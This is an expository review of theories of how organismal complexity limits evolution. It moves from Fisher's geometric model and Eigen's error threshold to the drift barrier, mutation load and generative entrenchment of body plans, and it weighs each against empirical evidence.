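Orr's comparison assumes that mutations have the same total size r in simple and complex organisms. Hwang, Park and Krug (2016), in *Genotypic complexity of Fisher's geometric model*, discuss an alternative in which a mutation shifts each trait by the same typical amount however many traits there are, so its total size grows with √n. They think this version has more empirical support. It removes the cost of complexity when mutations are small enough, because the forward part of a step no longer shrinks as traits are added. For larger mutations it makes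 the cost worse, because the sideways part grows. For example, mutations of size 0.2z in an organism with 10 traits have size 0.63z in one with 100. Their chance of helping the larger organism is then 0.0008, compared with 0.16 if their size had stayed at 0.2z.

Orr compared how fast simple and complex organisms adapt, not how successful they are overall. He allowed that complexity might have ecological advantages that more than make up for slower adaptation.

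### Restricting each mutation to a few traits

The model makes three further assumptions that are unlikely to hold in nature: every mutation affects every trait, selection is equally strong on all traits, and the optimum never moves. In *Modularity and the Cost of Complexity*, Welch and Waxman (2003) modified the model in several ways to see whether the cost would disappear, focusing on modularity, in which each mutation affects only one group of traits. The changes reduced the cost only to a limited extent. With modular mutations, the rate of adaptation still fell at least as fast as 1/n, and under some conditions modularity made adaptation slower.

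Modularity helps most when only one trait needs to change. Suppose that 99 of an organism's 100 traits are already at their best values, and that each mutation changes a single trait by 0.2z. One mutation in a hundred affects the trait that needs changing, and half of those push it the wrong way, so 0.5% of mutations help, compared with 16% without modularity. Adaptation is still about six times as fast with modularity, because each helpful mutation moves the trait straight toward its optimum without disturbing the others. The 1/n remains because the share of mutations that affect this trait falls as the number of traits rises.

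The same mutations can't help if all 100 traits are equally far from their best values. Each trait is then off by only 0.1z, so a change of 0.2z in a single trait overshoots too far to bring the organism closer to the optimum. A mutation of the same total size spread across all the traits still has a 16% chance of helping.

The remaining factor of 1/n applies to progress per mutation, and an organism with ten times as many traits may well have more genes, and so more mutations in each generation. If the supply of mutations grew in proportion to the number of traits, it would cancel this factor, but not the much steeper decline in the table, which requires each mutation to affect many traits. It is therefore important to measure how many traits real mutations affect. Welch and Waxman noted in 2003 that there was little evidence on whether the cost of complexity applies in nature.

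### Moving targets and extra peaks

According to *Fisher's Geometric Model with a Moving Optimum*, when a changing environment moves the optimum, more complex organisms take larger steps, the opposite of what Orr found for a fixed optimum. A likely reason is that complex organisms wait longer for a helpful mutation. Meanwhile, the optimum moves further away, making larger mutations more likely to help. The larger steps are therefore not evidence that complex organisms keep up better.

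More traits also do not necessarily make the landscape more rugged. Fisher's model has a single fitness peak in the space of traits, but it can have several in the space of genotypes. Suppose an organism has one trait, which is one unit below its best value, and two available mutations that each add one unit. Either mutation alone takes the organism to the optimum, but both together overshoot it by one unit, so each single mutant is a peak even with only one trait. Hwang and colleagues showed that adding traits can raise or lower the number of peaks, depending on the other quantities in the model. They consider it misleading to call the number of traits, n, "complexity" without qualification. Welch and Waxman suggested that an additional trait could free a population from a local peak by giving it a new direction for improvement.

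An organism can thus be complex in Orr's sense without being complex in Kauffman's. The two arguments can't simply be added together.

### Counting traits that matter unequally

The assumption that selection is equally strong on all traits makes a large difference. Martin and Lenormand (2006), in *A General Multivariate Extension of Fisher's Geometrical Model*, let selection be stronger on some traits than on others and let mutations change certain traits together. They described the organism by a new set of independent directions, each of which can combine several traits. Each direction has a number, λ, for how strongly mutations along it typically affect fitness. If all the λ are equal, Fisher's original model applies. If they differ, the organism behaves approximately as if it had a smaller number of equally important traits:

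n<sub>e</sub> = n / (1 + CV²),

where CV is the standard deviation of the λ divided by their mean. If one of 100 directions has a λ a hundred times that of each of the others, n<sub>e</sub> is only about 3.9. In Martin and Lenormand's model, n<sub>e</sub> and not n determines the speed of adaptation.

This number can be estimated without identifying any traits. When an organism at its optimum has many equally important traits, mutations all do about the same amount of harm, whereas with few traits some do far more harm than others. In the model, n<sub>e</sub> is twice the square of the average harm divided by the variance in harm. Martin and Lenormand applied this to experimental data from several species, using the number of genes as a rough measure of complexity. As the model predicts, mutations were more harmful and their effects less variable in species with more genes. But n<sub>e</sub>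 ranged only from 0.2 to 2.5 between bacteria and fruit flies. Even with three traits, a mutation of size 0.2z has a 45% chance of helping, close to the maximum of 50%. Martin and Lenormand concluded that a cost of complexity may exist but is much weaker than earlier theory had suggested.

These estimates deserve some caution, because an organism can't have 0.2 traits and other methods give much higher numbers. Tenaillon lists estimates of 9 and 26 for the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, and of 10 and 40 for two viruses. Viruses are unlikely to have more traits under selection than fruit flies, so the methods probably measure different things. Tenaillon suggests that the low figures may reflect how many traits one mutation affects, not how many the organism has. In that case they would be a poor guide to long-term adaptation, which depends on the total number of traits.

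Newer data also point to a small number of dimensions. *Genotype-fitness mapping of adaptive mutants reveals shifting low-dimensional structure across divergent environments* found that a few dimensions were enough to explain the differences in fitness around every environment tested. Mutants that had adapted to one environment did not show many more side effects on fitness in very different ones. However, these mutants had already succeeded under selection, so they may not be typical of new mutations.

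Assigning a single level of complexity to a whole organism may also be a mistake. *Gene-level complexity explains genome-wide variation in the distribution of fitness effects* reports that Fisher's model fits the effects of mutations across a genome better when each gene has its own complexity. If so, a complex organism could adapt quickly through mutations in its simpler genes.

### Where adaptation stops

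Orr assumed that harmful mutations never spread, so his populations keep approaching the optimum. But in a finite population, drift spreads slightly harmful mutations. Near the optimum, where helpful mutations are rare, the fitness lost to harmful mutations eventually balances the fitness gained from helpful ones. Average fitness then settles below the maximum, a shortfall biologists call the genetic load.

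Labourel, Bansept and McCandlish (2026), in *Weakest link epistasis and the geometry of genetic load*, calculated the load for organisms that are only as fit as their worst trait. A chain of enzymes works roughly like this, since the slowest enzyme limits how much the whole chain produces. In this model, improving any other trait does nothing, so complex organisms might seem certain to do worse than under Fisher's rule, in which all traits contribute. The load turns out to be

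nb / (N + nb),

where N is the effective population size (the size that determines the strength of drift) and b measures how much more common poor trait values are than good ones among all possible genotypes. When good and poor values are equally common, b is 1, and the load is the same as in a version of Fisher's model where fitness falls in a straight line with distance. With a population of 10,000, the load is 0.1% for 10 traits, 9% for 1,000 and 50% for 10,000.

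The load rises with n because genotypes in which every trait is good become rarer. If all values of each trait are equally common, then with ten traits only one genotype in 1,024 has every trait in the better half of its range. As long as each mutation is as likely as its reverse, the balance between selection and drift depends on how common genotypes of each fitness are, not on which mutations connect them. Limiting each mutation to a few traits therefore does not reduce the load, although it can help a population adapt faster.

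The number of traits appears in the formula only multiplied by b, so measuring fitness cannot separate the two. An organism with 10 traits and a b of 100 has the same load as one with 1,000 traits and a b of 1. Labourel and colleagues cite data on molecules consistent with values of b spanning several orders of magnitude. Earlier estimates of n from the load, including those for the two viruses, could therefore be far too high. The load might also help explain why most enzymes are only moderately efficient, even though engineers can often make them hundreds or thousands of times faster.

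Load measures how far an organism's fitness falls short of that of the best possible organism with the same number of traits, so a complex organism with a larger load than a simple one is not necessarily less fit. A new function can raise an organism's fitness even if selection never perfects that function.

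## Copying errors as a limit on genome size

Kauffman's and Orr's arguments are mainly about how a population gains fitness, but a population also has to keep its gains despite copying errors in every generation. In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen showed that selection can preserve a sequence only up to a certain length, which depends on the accuracy of copying. Complexity here means genome length, or more exactly the number of sites where a change does harm. A population at Eigen's limit could still replace one useful sequence with another, but it could not increase the total length of useful sequence.

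### A sequence competing with its own miscopies

*Selforganization of Matter and the Evolution of Biological Macromolecules* (Eigen, 1971) presents a theory that covers any number of competing molecules. The simplest version has two types, a master sequence and its mutants. The master copies itself σ times as fast as the mutants do. It has L sites, each with a chance u of a copying error, so a copy is perfect with probability (1 − u)<sup>L</sup>. Mutants never mutate back into the master, and a steady outflow keeps the total number of molecules constant.

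For every copy that a mutant makes, the master makes σ copies, of which σ(1 − u)<sup>L</sup> are perfect. If that number is above 1, the master gains on the mutants whenever it is rare. If it is below 1, the master disappears, even though it is the fittest sequence present. Taking logarithms, and using the fact that ln(1 − u) is close to −u when u is small, gives the error threshold:

L < ln σ / u

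With σ = 10 and an error rate of 1%, the limit is about 230 sites. The master sequence makes up 30% of the population if it has 100 sites, 4% if it has 200, and none of it beyond the limit. Past that point the population persists, because the model fixes its size, and the mutants keep copying themselves, but selection no longer maintains any particular sequence.

A larger advantage helps very little, because the limit grows only with the logarithm of σ. Raising σ from 10 to 100 doubles the limit to 460 sites. Lowering the error rate to 0.01% while keeping σ at 10 raises the limit a hundredfold, to 23,000. Eigen concluded that copying must become more accurate as the information in a species grows.

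### Eigen's paradox

Accurate copying requires enzymes, but the genes for those enzymes may be too long to persist without it. This is Eigen's paradox, a problem for theories in which life began with self-copying RNA. *RNA World Modeling* cites an estimate by the biologist John Maynard Smith that, without enzymes, a self-copying RNA molecule could have at most about 100 units, even if copying were 99% accurate. That corresponds to a σ of about 2.7. A gene of 100 units can encode a protein of only 33 amino acids.

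The paradox is less severe if the first enzymes were made of RNA. Many such molecules, called ribozymes, have fewer than 100 units, and their function depends largely on their folded shape, which many mutations leave unchanged. If a share λ of mutations is neutral in this way, the limit rises to about ln σ / [u(1 − λ)]. Szilágyi, Kun and Szathmáry (2014), in *Local Neutral Networks Help Maintain Inaccurately Replicating Ribozymes*, report that this raises the tolerable error rate from 3.3% to 5.3% for one natural ribozyme and from 4.2% to 14.4% for another. They also estimated the threshold for 305 ribozymes and other functional RNAs, and found that selection could maintain all of them at 99% copying accuracy. These estimates are somewhat generous because they ignore sites where the exact unit matters as well as the shape.

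A laboratory experiment has since demonstrated the threshold. In 2024 Nikolaos Papastavrou, David Horning and Gerald Joyce used two RNA-copying ribozymes, one more accurate than the other, to copy a small RNA-cutting ribozyme through repeated rounds of selection. The population copied by the less accurate ribozyme drifted toward random sequences and lost the ability to cut, while the other population kept the ability and evolved variants that were easier to copy. However, the paradox is about whether a copier can maintain itself, and the copiers in this experiment were much longer than the molecule they copied.

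A genome also needs more than one functional RNA. *Dynamics and stability in prebiotic information integration* divides the proposed solutions into two families. In one, length and accuracy increase together by small steps. This works only if each added stretch of sequence improves copying enough to offset the extra errors it brings, and nobody has shown that a continuous series of such steps exists. In the other, several short molecules coexist, each carrying part of the information. Eigen and Peter Schuster proposed a version called the hypercycle, in which the molecules form a ring and each helps to copy the next. A mutant that is helped by the molecule before it but doesn't help the one after it can destroy the hypercycle if it copies faster than competing molecules.

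Enclosing the molecules in primitive cells limits the damage, because cells full of such parasites divide more slowly. But a cell that splits its genes at random between its daughters may leave one daughter without a particular gene, and this happens more often when there are more genes. Szilágyi and colleagues think life could have begun with molecules spreading over mineral surfaces, and that the move into cells required copying about ten times as accurate as the best ribozymes they knew of could achieve.

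### More genes, less selection on each

Kauffman and Levin describe a second limit on complex organisms, separate from the falling height of reachable peaks, which they credit to the population geneticist Warren Ewens. In the model, an organism has N genes, each with a better and a worse variant, and there is no epistasis. Each better variant contributes 1/N of total fitness. As N grows, selection on each gene weakens, but mutation still turns better variants into worse ones at the same rate.

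The table shows the balance between the two in a population too large for drift to matter. It assumes that each better variant raises fitness by 1/N and that one in 100,000 copies of each gene mutates per generation, in either direction.

| Genes | Benefit of each better variant | Share of genes with the worse variant | Worse variants per individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 10 |
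| 10,000 | 0.01% | 9% | 900 |
| 100,000 | 0.001% | 38% | 38,000 |

At 50%, selection would have no effect. Kauffman and Levin write that the number of worse variants grows with the square root of N, but in the model they describe, the number at first grows with the square of N.

They regard Eigen's threshold as a rediscovery of this result. Both arise because errors per genome increase with length while the total strength of selection does not. But in the two-type version of Eigen's model, a single error removes the master sequence's whole advantage, so the population keeps that sequence up to a certain length and abruptly loses it beyond that. In Kauffman and Levin's model, an error removes only 1/N of the advantage, so the decline is gradual.

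Their result also depends on dividing a fixed amount of fitness among the genes, as their first limit largely did. If every better variant raised fitness by 1% however many genes there were, the share of worse variants would stay at 0.1%. That landscape would have no threshold either, only a steady increase in the number of harmful variants that each individual carries. *Eco-evolutionary dynamics, coding structure and the information threshold* notes that the traditional threshold assumes a landscape with a single peak that never moves. Real landscapes lie somewhere between one where any error severely reduces fitness and one where every error reduces it slightly. Hordijk, Kauffman and Stadler, in *Average Fitness Differences on NK Landscapes*, connect the threshold to the typical difference in fitness between neighbouring genotypes, which depends closely on ruggedness. A sharp limit on genome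 length therefore exists only on certain landscapes, and the error rate alone is not enough to derive one.

### How close real genomes come to the threshold

RNA viruses are the best place to look for a real limit, because most of them copy their genomes without correcting errors. Their genomes are often about 10,000 bases (10 kb) long, whereas those of some DNA viruses exceed 2,500 kb. According to *Hypercycle*, a review of Eigen and Schuster's idea, the genome size of any organism is roughly the inverse of its error rate per site, which would mean about one mutation per genome copy. Many RNA viruses have a mutation rate close to that.

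Organisms with DNA genomes make far fewer copying errors than the error threshold allows. In 1991 the geneticist John Drake compared microbes, including viruses that infect bacteria, with genomes of about 6,400 to 42 million bases. Their error rates per base differed about ten-thousandfold, but all had roughly 0.003 mutations per genome per copying, or one in every 300 copies. This regularity is known as Drake's rule. If the fittest sequence reproduces ten times as fast as its mutants (σ = 10), the threshold is 2.3 errors per copy, more than 700 times their rate. At the microbes' error rate, even a sequence only 0.3% fitter than its mutants would survive.

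Nidoviruses, the group that includes coronaviruses, provide more direct evidence about whether copying errors limit genome size. Many have an enzyme that removes these errors, and Neuman, Smart and colleagues (2025), in *Giant RNA genomes*, conclude that acquiring it allowed an ancestral nidovirus's genome to grow beyond 20 kb. The smallest known animal nidovirus has a 12.7 kb genome and lacks the enzyme, according to the survey *Genome sizes of animal RNA viruses reflect phylogenetic constraints*.

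Two coronaviruses survived the impairment of this enzyme even though their mutation rates rose 15- to 20-fold, according to earlier work reviewed by He, Su and colleagues (2026) in *Recovery of proofreading-impaired SARS-CoV-2 reveals a mutator phenotype*. Coronaviruses normally make roughly one error per million sites, so this increase would give a 30 kb genome about half an error per copy, still below the threshold for σ = 10. He and colleagues found that the virus that causes COVID-19 also tolerates weakened proofreading, but needs a minimum amount of the enzyme's activity to survive. The enzyme may also help the virus evade its host's defences, so that minimum need not be an error threshold.

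Other large viruses appear to lack proofreading. Petrone, Grove and colleagues (2024), in *A ~40-kb flavi-like virus does not encode a known error-correcting mechanism*, describe a virus from a Sydney Harbour sea sponge with a genome of 39.8 kb. It refutes the idea that RNA genomes above 30 kb require a recognisable proofreading enzyme, but not the threshold itself, because nobody has measured the virus's error rate. With σ = 10, a genome of this length is too long if one site in 10,000 is miscopied, but well within the limit at one in 100,000, and the error rates of RNA viruses span that whole range.

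The record for the largest RNA genome has continued to rise. In *New giant RNA virus discovered during mass oyster die-offs* (2025), the University of British Columbia announced a nidovirus of Pacific oysters with a 64 kb genome, among the largest now known. *Giant RNA genomes* proposes that the next limit for nidoviruses may be how accurately the host's cells translate RNA into protein, since these viruses make very long proteins. If so, translation errors, rather than copying errors, would limit the size of their genomes.

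### The drift barrier

Drake's rule may hold because inaccurate copying keeps genomes short, or because long genomes have more sites to damage, which leads selection to favour accurate copying. The geneticist Michael Lynch developed the second idea into a theory of how far selection can lower the mutation rate.

A gene variant that improves copying benefits its carriers only indirectly, by sparing their descendants some harmful mutations. Suppose an asexual microbe suffers 0.001 harmful mutations per generation, and a new variant reduces this by a tenth. The variant's advantage is then about 0.0001. Drift outweighs any advantage much smaller than 1 divided by the effective population size, so selection can favour the variant when that size is 100 million but not when it is 1,000. As copying improves, each further refinement prevents fewer mutations, until its advantage is too small for selection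 to favour it. Lynch calls this point the drift barrier.

The theory predicts more mutations per site in species with small populations. Humans, with a historical effective population size of around 10,000, have about 12 new mutations per billion sites per generation. The bacterium *Escherichia coli*, whose populations are vastly larger, has about 0.2. Lynch points out that the cells that give rise to human eggs and sperm copy DNA extremely accurately at each division. But these cells divide many times per generation, and selection acts on the total number of mutations.

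The comparison across species is suggestive, but the causes are hard to separate because species with small populations also tend to have large bodies and long lives. RNA viruses are an exception, since they have enormous populations but copy their genomes very inaccurately. Proofreading takes time, and a virus that copies itself slowly may lose to a faster one, so copying accuracy probably depends on selection for speed as well as on drift.

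If Lynch is right, the mutation rates of DNA-based organisms reflect how precisely selection can adjust copying, and they are poor evidence that genomes are as long as they can be. As a lineage acquires more useful DNA, selection for accurate copying gets stronger. The remaining difficulty for complex animals is their often small populations, which weaken that selection.

### A 25-megabyte bound, and why it failed

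Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, tried to calculate the maximum for mammals. He began with how much selection a population can sustain. If parents have four children on average and two survive to breed, selection eliminates half the possibilities, which is one bit of information per generation. He took this measure from earlier work by Robert Worden. *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden, 2022) restates that work's claim that selection pressure on part of an organism limits how fast genetic information expressed in that part can increase.

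Yudkowsky combined this with an old principle of population genetics, "one mutation, one death". A mutation that kills one carrier in 10,000 spreads to about 10,000 carriers before it causes a death, so a mild mutation causes as many deaths as a severe one. If one bit of selection can remove about one mutation per generation, and one site in 100 million mutates, then selection can maintain about 100 million sites. Each site holds two bits, so together they hold about 25 megabytes.

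Yudkowsky wrote a simulation to check the argument, and the results contradicted it. A reader, Wei Dai, rewrote the program and found that the maintainable information grew with 1/u², where u is the error rate per site, rather than with 1/u as Yudkowsky's reasoning implied. With an error rate of 0.5% per site, Yudkowsky's bound is 200 sites, but in a simulated population of 1,000 with 1,000 sites each, about 947 sites remained intact. Yudkowsky added a warning to the post and advised readers not to cite the calculation.

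According to a summary on LessWrong, the discussion site that hosts the post, the mistake was to overlook that one death can remove many mutations. If individuals carry N harmful mutations on average, and mating shuffles these at random, the number varies between individuals by about √N. Removing the worse half of the population then lowers the average by about 0.8√N. If all three billion sites of the human genome mattered, each copy would acquire 30 harmful mutations per generation. Selection would remove mutations as fast as they arose once the average copy carried about 1,400, or fewer than one per two million sites, since 0.8 × √1,400 is about 30.

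This depends on shuffling, because without it the mutations in a lineage stay together. When another reader removed sex from the program, the quantity of information fell and the 1/u² relation disappeared. The corrected result also makes the generous assumption that selection removes exactly the worst half in every generation. In nature, luck kills many fit individuals, so the true capacity is below the simulation's estimate.

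Genome comparisons are now evidence against Yudkowsky's original maximum. In 2023 the Zoonomia project compared 240 species of mammals and found that at least 332 million sites in the human genome have changed less than they would have without selection, which is more than three times that maximum.

### Does human mutation load show a limit?

Mutation load is the fitness that a population loses to harmful mutations. In 1937 the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane showed that this loss depends on how many harmful mutations arise and hardly at all on how harmful each one is. If each offspring has U new harmful mutations, the population's average fitness is about e<sup>−U</sup> times that of an individual with no harmful mutations.

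A human child has about 70 new mutations, most of them at sites where they do nothing. Roughly seven fall at sites that the Zoonomia project found to be conserved, and some of those are harmless too. If two are harmful, average fitness is 14% of the mutation-free level. Assuming that all of a mutation-free couple's children would survive to adulthood, an average couple would need about 15 births to replace themselves. If all seven mutations are harmful, they would need more than 2,000. In 2017, Dan Graur used similar reasoning to argue that no more than a quarter of the human genome can be functional.

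Ewens and two colleagues replied in 2020 that load sets no such limit, because people compete only with others who also carry harmful mutations. Suppose that each harmful mutation lowers fitness by 0.2% and two arise per child. The average person then carries about 1,000, and an exceptionally lucky person, three standard deviations below the average, carries about 905. The average person is about 17% less fit than the lucky one, so the same calculation gives 2.4 births per couple instead of 15. Their position is more convincing because human populations have grown under a load that would be unsustainable by the older calculation.

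Drift does set a limit that human evolution has probably reached. In a population with an effective size of 10,000, selection barely acts on a fitness difference of 0.005%. A site with a smaller effect on fitness will decay however short the rest of the genome is, and a function that depends on thousands of such sites is hard to maintain.

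## Generative entrenchment and the stability of animal body plans

The limit on genome size depends on how many sites matter, regardless of what they do. A different argument concerns the order in which an organism's parts develop. Later parts of an embryo build on earlier ones, so a change to an early part can damage everything built on it. The zoologist Rupert Riedl in the 1970s and the philosopher of biology William Wimsatt in the 1980s argued that early parts become steadily harder to change as more parts depend on them. In this argument, complexity means the number of parts that depend on other parts.

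Generative entrenchment could explain why body plans, the basic layouts shared by all members of a large animal group, have changed so little. Nearly all of today's body plans had appeared by the early Cambrian, more than 500 million years ago. Fish have since given rise to frogs, snakes and bats, but all of these still have a nerve cord along the back.

### Counting what depends on a part

Riedl defined a feature's burden as the number of later features that depend on it, and he estimated that some features carry 1,000 or even 10,000 times the burden of others. In *Form and Law*, Schmitt (2026) reproduces Riedl's graph of burden against how long features had stayed fixed. In this graph, features with a thousand times the burden had stayed fixed a hundred times as long. Schmitt leaves open whether the graph is correct.

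Wimsatt and Schank (2004), in *Generative Entrenchment, Modularity and Evolvability*, represent an organism as a network, with an arrow from each part to the parts it directly affects. A part's generative entrenchment (Wimsatt's term) is the number of other parts it affects, directly or indirectly. In the simplest models, the chance that a change to the part is an improvement falls exponentially with this number.

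Suppose an organism has seven parts, A to G. B and C build on A, D and E build on B, and F and G build on C. A mutation improves one part, but each part that depends on it has only an 80% chance of still working. The last column shows what happens after an eighth part, H, which builds on D, has evolved.

| Part that changes | Parts that depend on it | Chance that all of them still work | Chance once H exists |
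|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 26% | 21% |
| B | 2 | 64% | 51% |
| C | 2 | 64% | 64% |
| D | 0 | 100% | 80% |
| E, F or G | 0 | 100% | 100% |

Losing A would remove all seven original parts, while losing G would remove only G. Adding a part anywhere makes A harder to change but leaves most of the other parts as easy to change as before.

In a tree that branches in the same way but has 1,023 parts, a change to A would have about one chance in 10<sup>99</sup> of leaving everything working. But 512 of the parts would have no dependents, and the average part would have eight. If the 1,023 parts formed a single chain instead, the average would be 511. Entrenchment therefore makes an organism's oldest foundations harder to improve as the organism grows more complex, but the size of its effect on the whole organism varies with how the parts depend on one another.

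The exponential fall is probably too steep. If Riedl's graph is roughly right, a thousand dependents make a feature last about a hundred times longer, whereas the calculation above would make it practically permanent. Real parts can often adjust to a change in the parts they build on. Wimsatt and Schank also say that modularity, duplicated genes and backup systems should reduce entrenchment, and that their models don't adequately account for them.

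Entrenchment can also help selection preserve an organism's existing structure. Kauffman simulated populations of 100 gene networks, each with 20 genes and 20 connections, in which every correct connection added equally to fitness. After 1,000 generations, mutation had replaced about 45% of the correct connections, and he concluded that selection could not maintain the specific wiring of a large network. Wimsatt and Schank repeated the simulation but made the loss of a connection reduce fitness more when more genes lay downstream of it. The networks still lost about half their correct connections, but nearly all the lost connections had few genes downstream. Selection can apparently preserve the connections that many genes depend on, even in a large network where mutation disrupts many of the others.

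### How parts acquire dependents

If genes gain dependents over time, old genes should affect more traits than young ones. Martin and Tate (2024), in *Pleiotropy increases with gene age in six model multicellular eukaryotes*, tested this in humans, mice, zebrafish, fruit flies, a nematode worm and thale cress, using about 13,700 to 27,900 genes per species. They dated each gene by the most distantly related species that has a version of it. They measured pleiotropy by the number of biological processes that a database lists for the gene and, separately, by the number of other proteins that interact with the gene's protein.

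Older genes were more pleiotropic in all six species by both measures. In humans and mice, the number of processes per gene rose quickly with age and then levelled off. Martin and Tate suggest that a gene with many functions becomes less able to take on new ones, as entrenchment would predict. Duplicated genes were generally more pleiotropic than single ones, although they had expected duplication to divide functions between the copies.

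The trend is a poor predictor of how many processes a particular gene takes part in. Assuming nearly all the genes were included in the statistical tests, a steady increase with age explains only about 0.3% of the variation in process counts among human genes, and less than 4% in fruit flies, where the fit was closest. The trend could also arise without any gene gaining functions. Lineages may lose single-function genes more readily, so that the surviving old genes are the ones that always had many functions. Old genes may also have higher counts because biologists have studied them more thoroughly, since the same genes occur in many laboratory species.

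Researchers have reconstructed how the dependence arose in one group of proteins, the steroid hormone receptors, which join together in pairs. The Max Planck Society's *Molecular time travel* (2020) describes how Georg Hochberg, Joseph Thornton and colleagues recreated ancient versions of these proteins and found that they worked just as well alone. Pairing has lasted for 450 million years even though it brought no detectable benefit.

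The explanation lies in the surfaces where the two proteins meet. On a single protein, mutations that make the surface repel water tend to disrupt folding, so selection removes them. Once two proteins pair up, the surfaces between them are hidden from water, so these mutations do no harm and accumulate. Eventually, separating the proteins would expose a large water-repelling patch and make them unstable or prone to clump. Hochberg and his colleagues found signs of the same process in most of the hundreds of families of paired or grouped proteins they examined.

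A later branch of the receptor family did stop pairing through this surface, after acquiring an extra tail that covers the patch. Those receptors now depend on the tail. Entrenchment here blocks a return to the earlier state, but the proteins can still improve in other ways. The receptors also show that dependence can build up through mutations that give no advantage, so an organism can become more entrenched without becoming fitter.

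### Kernels of gene networks

Many of the genes that control development make proteins that switch other genes on or off. Davidson and Erwin (2006), in *Gene Regulatory Networks and the Evolution of Animal Body Plans*, proposed that small groups of these genes, which they called kernels, are the most entrenched part of the regulatory network. A kernel marks out the region of the embryo where a particular body part will form. Its genes also regulate one another, so losing any one of them is likely to eliminate the whole body part. A kernel is hard to change because much of later development depends on it and because its own genes depend on one another.

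Davidson and Erwin's clearest example comes from sea urchins and starfish, whose last common ancestor lived about half a billion years ago. Both set up the gut with the same six genes, connected in the same way, although the connections around these genes have changed. The second example, a heart kernel common to flies and vertebrates, is less certain. Davidson and Erwin pieced it together from many publications, and some of the genes connect differently in the two groups.

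Genes at the other end of the network affect traits such as digestive enzymes and the properties of skin. These genes have few or no dependents, like G in the example, and they differ even between closely related species. Davidson and Erwin predicted that biologists would find a kernel behind every body part that characterizes a phylum, a major animal group such as arthropods or molluscs.

Two examples cannot establish such a general claim. Disabling a gene shows that later parts need it, but not that every possible change to it would fail. No one can yet count everything that depends on a gene and compare that count with how slowly the gene has changed. Peter and Davidson (2011) wrote in *Evolution of Gene Regulatory Networks that Control Embryonic Development* that no developmental network was known from beginning to end.

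They also review evidence that genes can change a great deal while the structure they build stays the same. One short stretch of DNA switches on a gene in a single stripe across the fruit fly embryo. In some related flies, more than 70% of the sites where proteins attach to this stretch are different, but the stripe is identical. Similar control sequences from flies that split from the fruit fly's lineage perhaps 100 million years ago still work normally when researchers insert them into fruit flies.

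Even the first steps of development can change in this way. In fruit flies, the protein made by the gene *bicoid* marks the head end of the egg. The gene exists only in certain flies, and other insects mark the head end by other means. Later development depends on having a head end in the right place, but any mechanism that provides one will work. Entrenchment therefore applies more to what a part contributes to later development than to the genes behind it, so counting the later steps that depend on a gene can exaggerate how hard that gene is to replace.

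### Seven neck vertebrae

Mice, humans and giraffes all have seven neck vertebrae, whereas swans have more than twenty. The biologist Frietson Galis argued in 1999 that mammals have kept seven because of pleiotropy. The genes that determine whether a vertebra belongs to the neck or the chest are also active in many other tissues, so mutations that change the number tend to cause serious defects elsewhere, and perhaps childhood cancers.

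In 2006 Galis and colleagues examined X-rays of human fetuses and infants who had died. Many had a rib on the seventh neck vertebra, a partial change from a neck vertebra into a chest vertebra. Only about 1% of adults have such a rib. The researchers concluded that most people who develop one die before they can reproduce, usually because of accompanying abnormalities.

These deaths occur mostly before or soon after birth, so competition for food or territory can't explain them. However, the rib may sometimes be a sign that something else disturbed the embryo, in which case its frequency among the dead is weaker evidence about mutations that change the number of vertebrae. The two groups of exceptions, sloths and manatees, show that the number can change. Galis and colleagues have suggested that these animals' slow metabolism makes the side effects less dangerous.

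The shape and size of the vertebrae have changed freely. As giraffes evolved longer necks, each of their seven neck vertebrae lengthened, but the entrenched number did not change.

### The hourglass

Vertebrate embryos of different species look most alike midway through development, when the main features of the vertebrate body appear, and less alike before and after. Biologists call this pattern the developmental hourglass. A young zebrafish embryo, for example, is a cap of cells on top of a large yolk, while a mouse embryo of similar age is a hollow ball. If more of later development depends on the earliest parts of an embryo than on any others, the earliest stages should instead be the most alike.

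Two studies in 2010 found an hourglass in gene activity as well. Alex Kalinka and colleagues compared six species of fruit fly and found that their gene activity was most similar in the middle of embryonic development. Tomislav Domazet-Lošo and Diethard Tautz ranked zebrafish genes by age and averaged the ranks at each stage of development, weighting each gene by its activity. By this measure, the genes active in mid-development were the oldest on average.

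Damatac, Ullrich and colleagues (2026), in *A cellular basis for the hourglass pattern in vertebrate embryogenesis*, compared gene activity in individual cells from 19 stages of mouse development and 17 of zebrafish. The two species were most similar in gene activity when the tube that becomes the brain and spinal cord was forming. Similarity peaked at this stage in every matching cell lineage they compared, including those of neurons, skin and the lining of blood vessels. The whole-embryo pattern therefore does not come only from averaging over different kinds of cell, at least in these two species.

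Wimsatt and Schank suspect that the early stages are entrenched within each lineage, but that different lineages have found different routes to a similar middle stage. Experiments on zebrafish, clawed frogs and chickens partly support this. Zeng and Irie (2026), in *Internalized Evolutionary Inertia on Body Plan Evolution*, report that disturbances did the most damage during gastrulation, when the embryo's main cell layers form, rather than at the more conserved middle stage that follows. Early disruption is more harmful, as entrenchment predicts, but harm does not explain why the middle stage is the most conserved. Zeng and Irie caution that the experimenters used only one, severe level of disturbance and did not measure how well the survivors later reproduced.

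The middle stages may also be conserved because they produce less variation. Zeng and Irie describe nematode lines that accumulated mutations without selection for beneficial ones. Their gene activity still varied least in the middle of development. The same was true of medaka fish embryos that were nearly identical genetically and raised in the same conditions. This robustness differs from entrenchment, in which changes arise but cause too much damage to spread. The two could be connected, since selection might favour robustness at stages that much else depends on. In vertebrates, genes that are active at many stages are especially common in the middle one, which is consistent with such a connection.

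The hourglass is also an imperfect guide to body plans. In sea urchins and their relatives, the most conserved stage comes before the five-sided adult body begins to form. A comparison of ten phyla found the reverse of an hourglass, with the middle stages differing most, though critics objected that it used only one species per phylum. According to *Phytomers, collet and founder cells* (2025), thale cress shows an hourglass when its seeds germinate and again when it begins to flower, long after the embryo has formed. Conserved gene activity may therefore accompany any switch between major stages of development.

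### Developmental limits or full niches

Entrenchment predicts that a new group of animals will diversify quickly at first, then more slowly as more features come to depend on existing ones. Hughes, Gerber and Wills (2013), in *Clades reach highest morphological disparity early in their evolution*, looked for this pattern in fossils of 98 animal groups. For each group, they calculated the point in its history around which its variety of body forms was balanced. Among the 63 groups that did not end in one of the five largest mass extinctions, this point came before the halfway mark on average, and it was significantly early three times as often as it was significantly late.

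Ecology could produce the same pattern. The first members of a group may find many empty niches (ways of making a living), while later species find most of them taken. Hughes and colleagues could not separate the two explanations. But they found that few early-peaking groups arose just after mass extinctions, when many niches should have been empty, and concluded that new key traits were a more likely cause than vacant niches. In a University of Bath announcement (2013), Gerber gave the example of fish that evolved legs and moved onto land.

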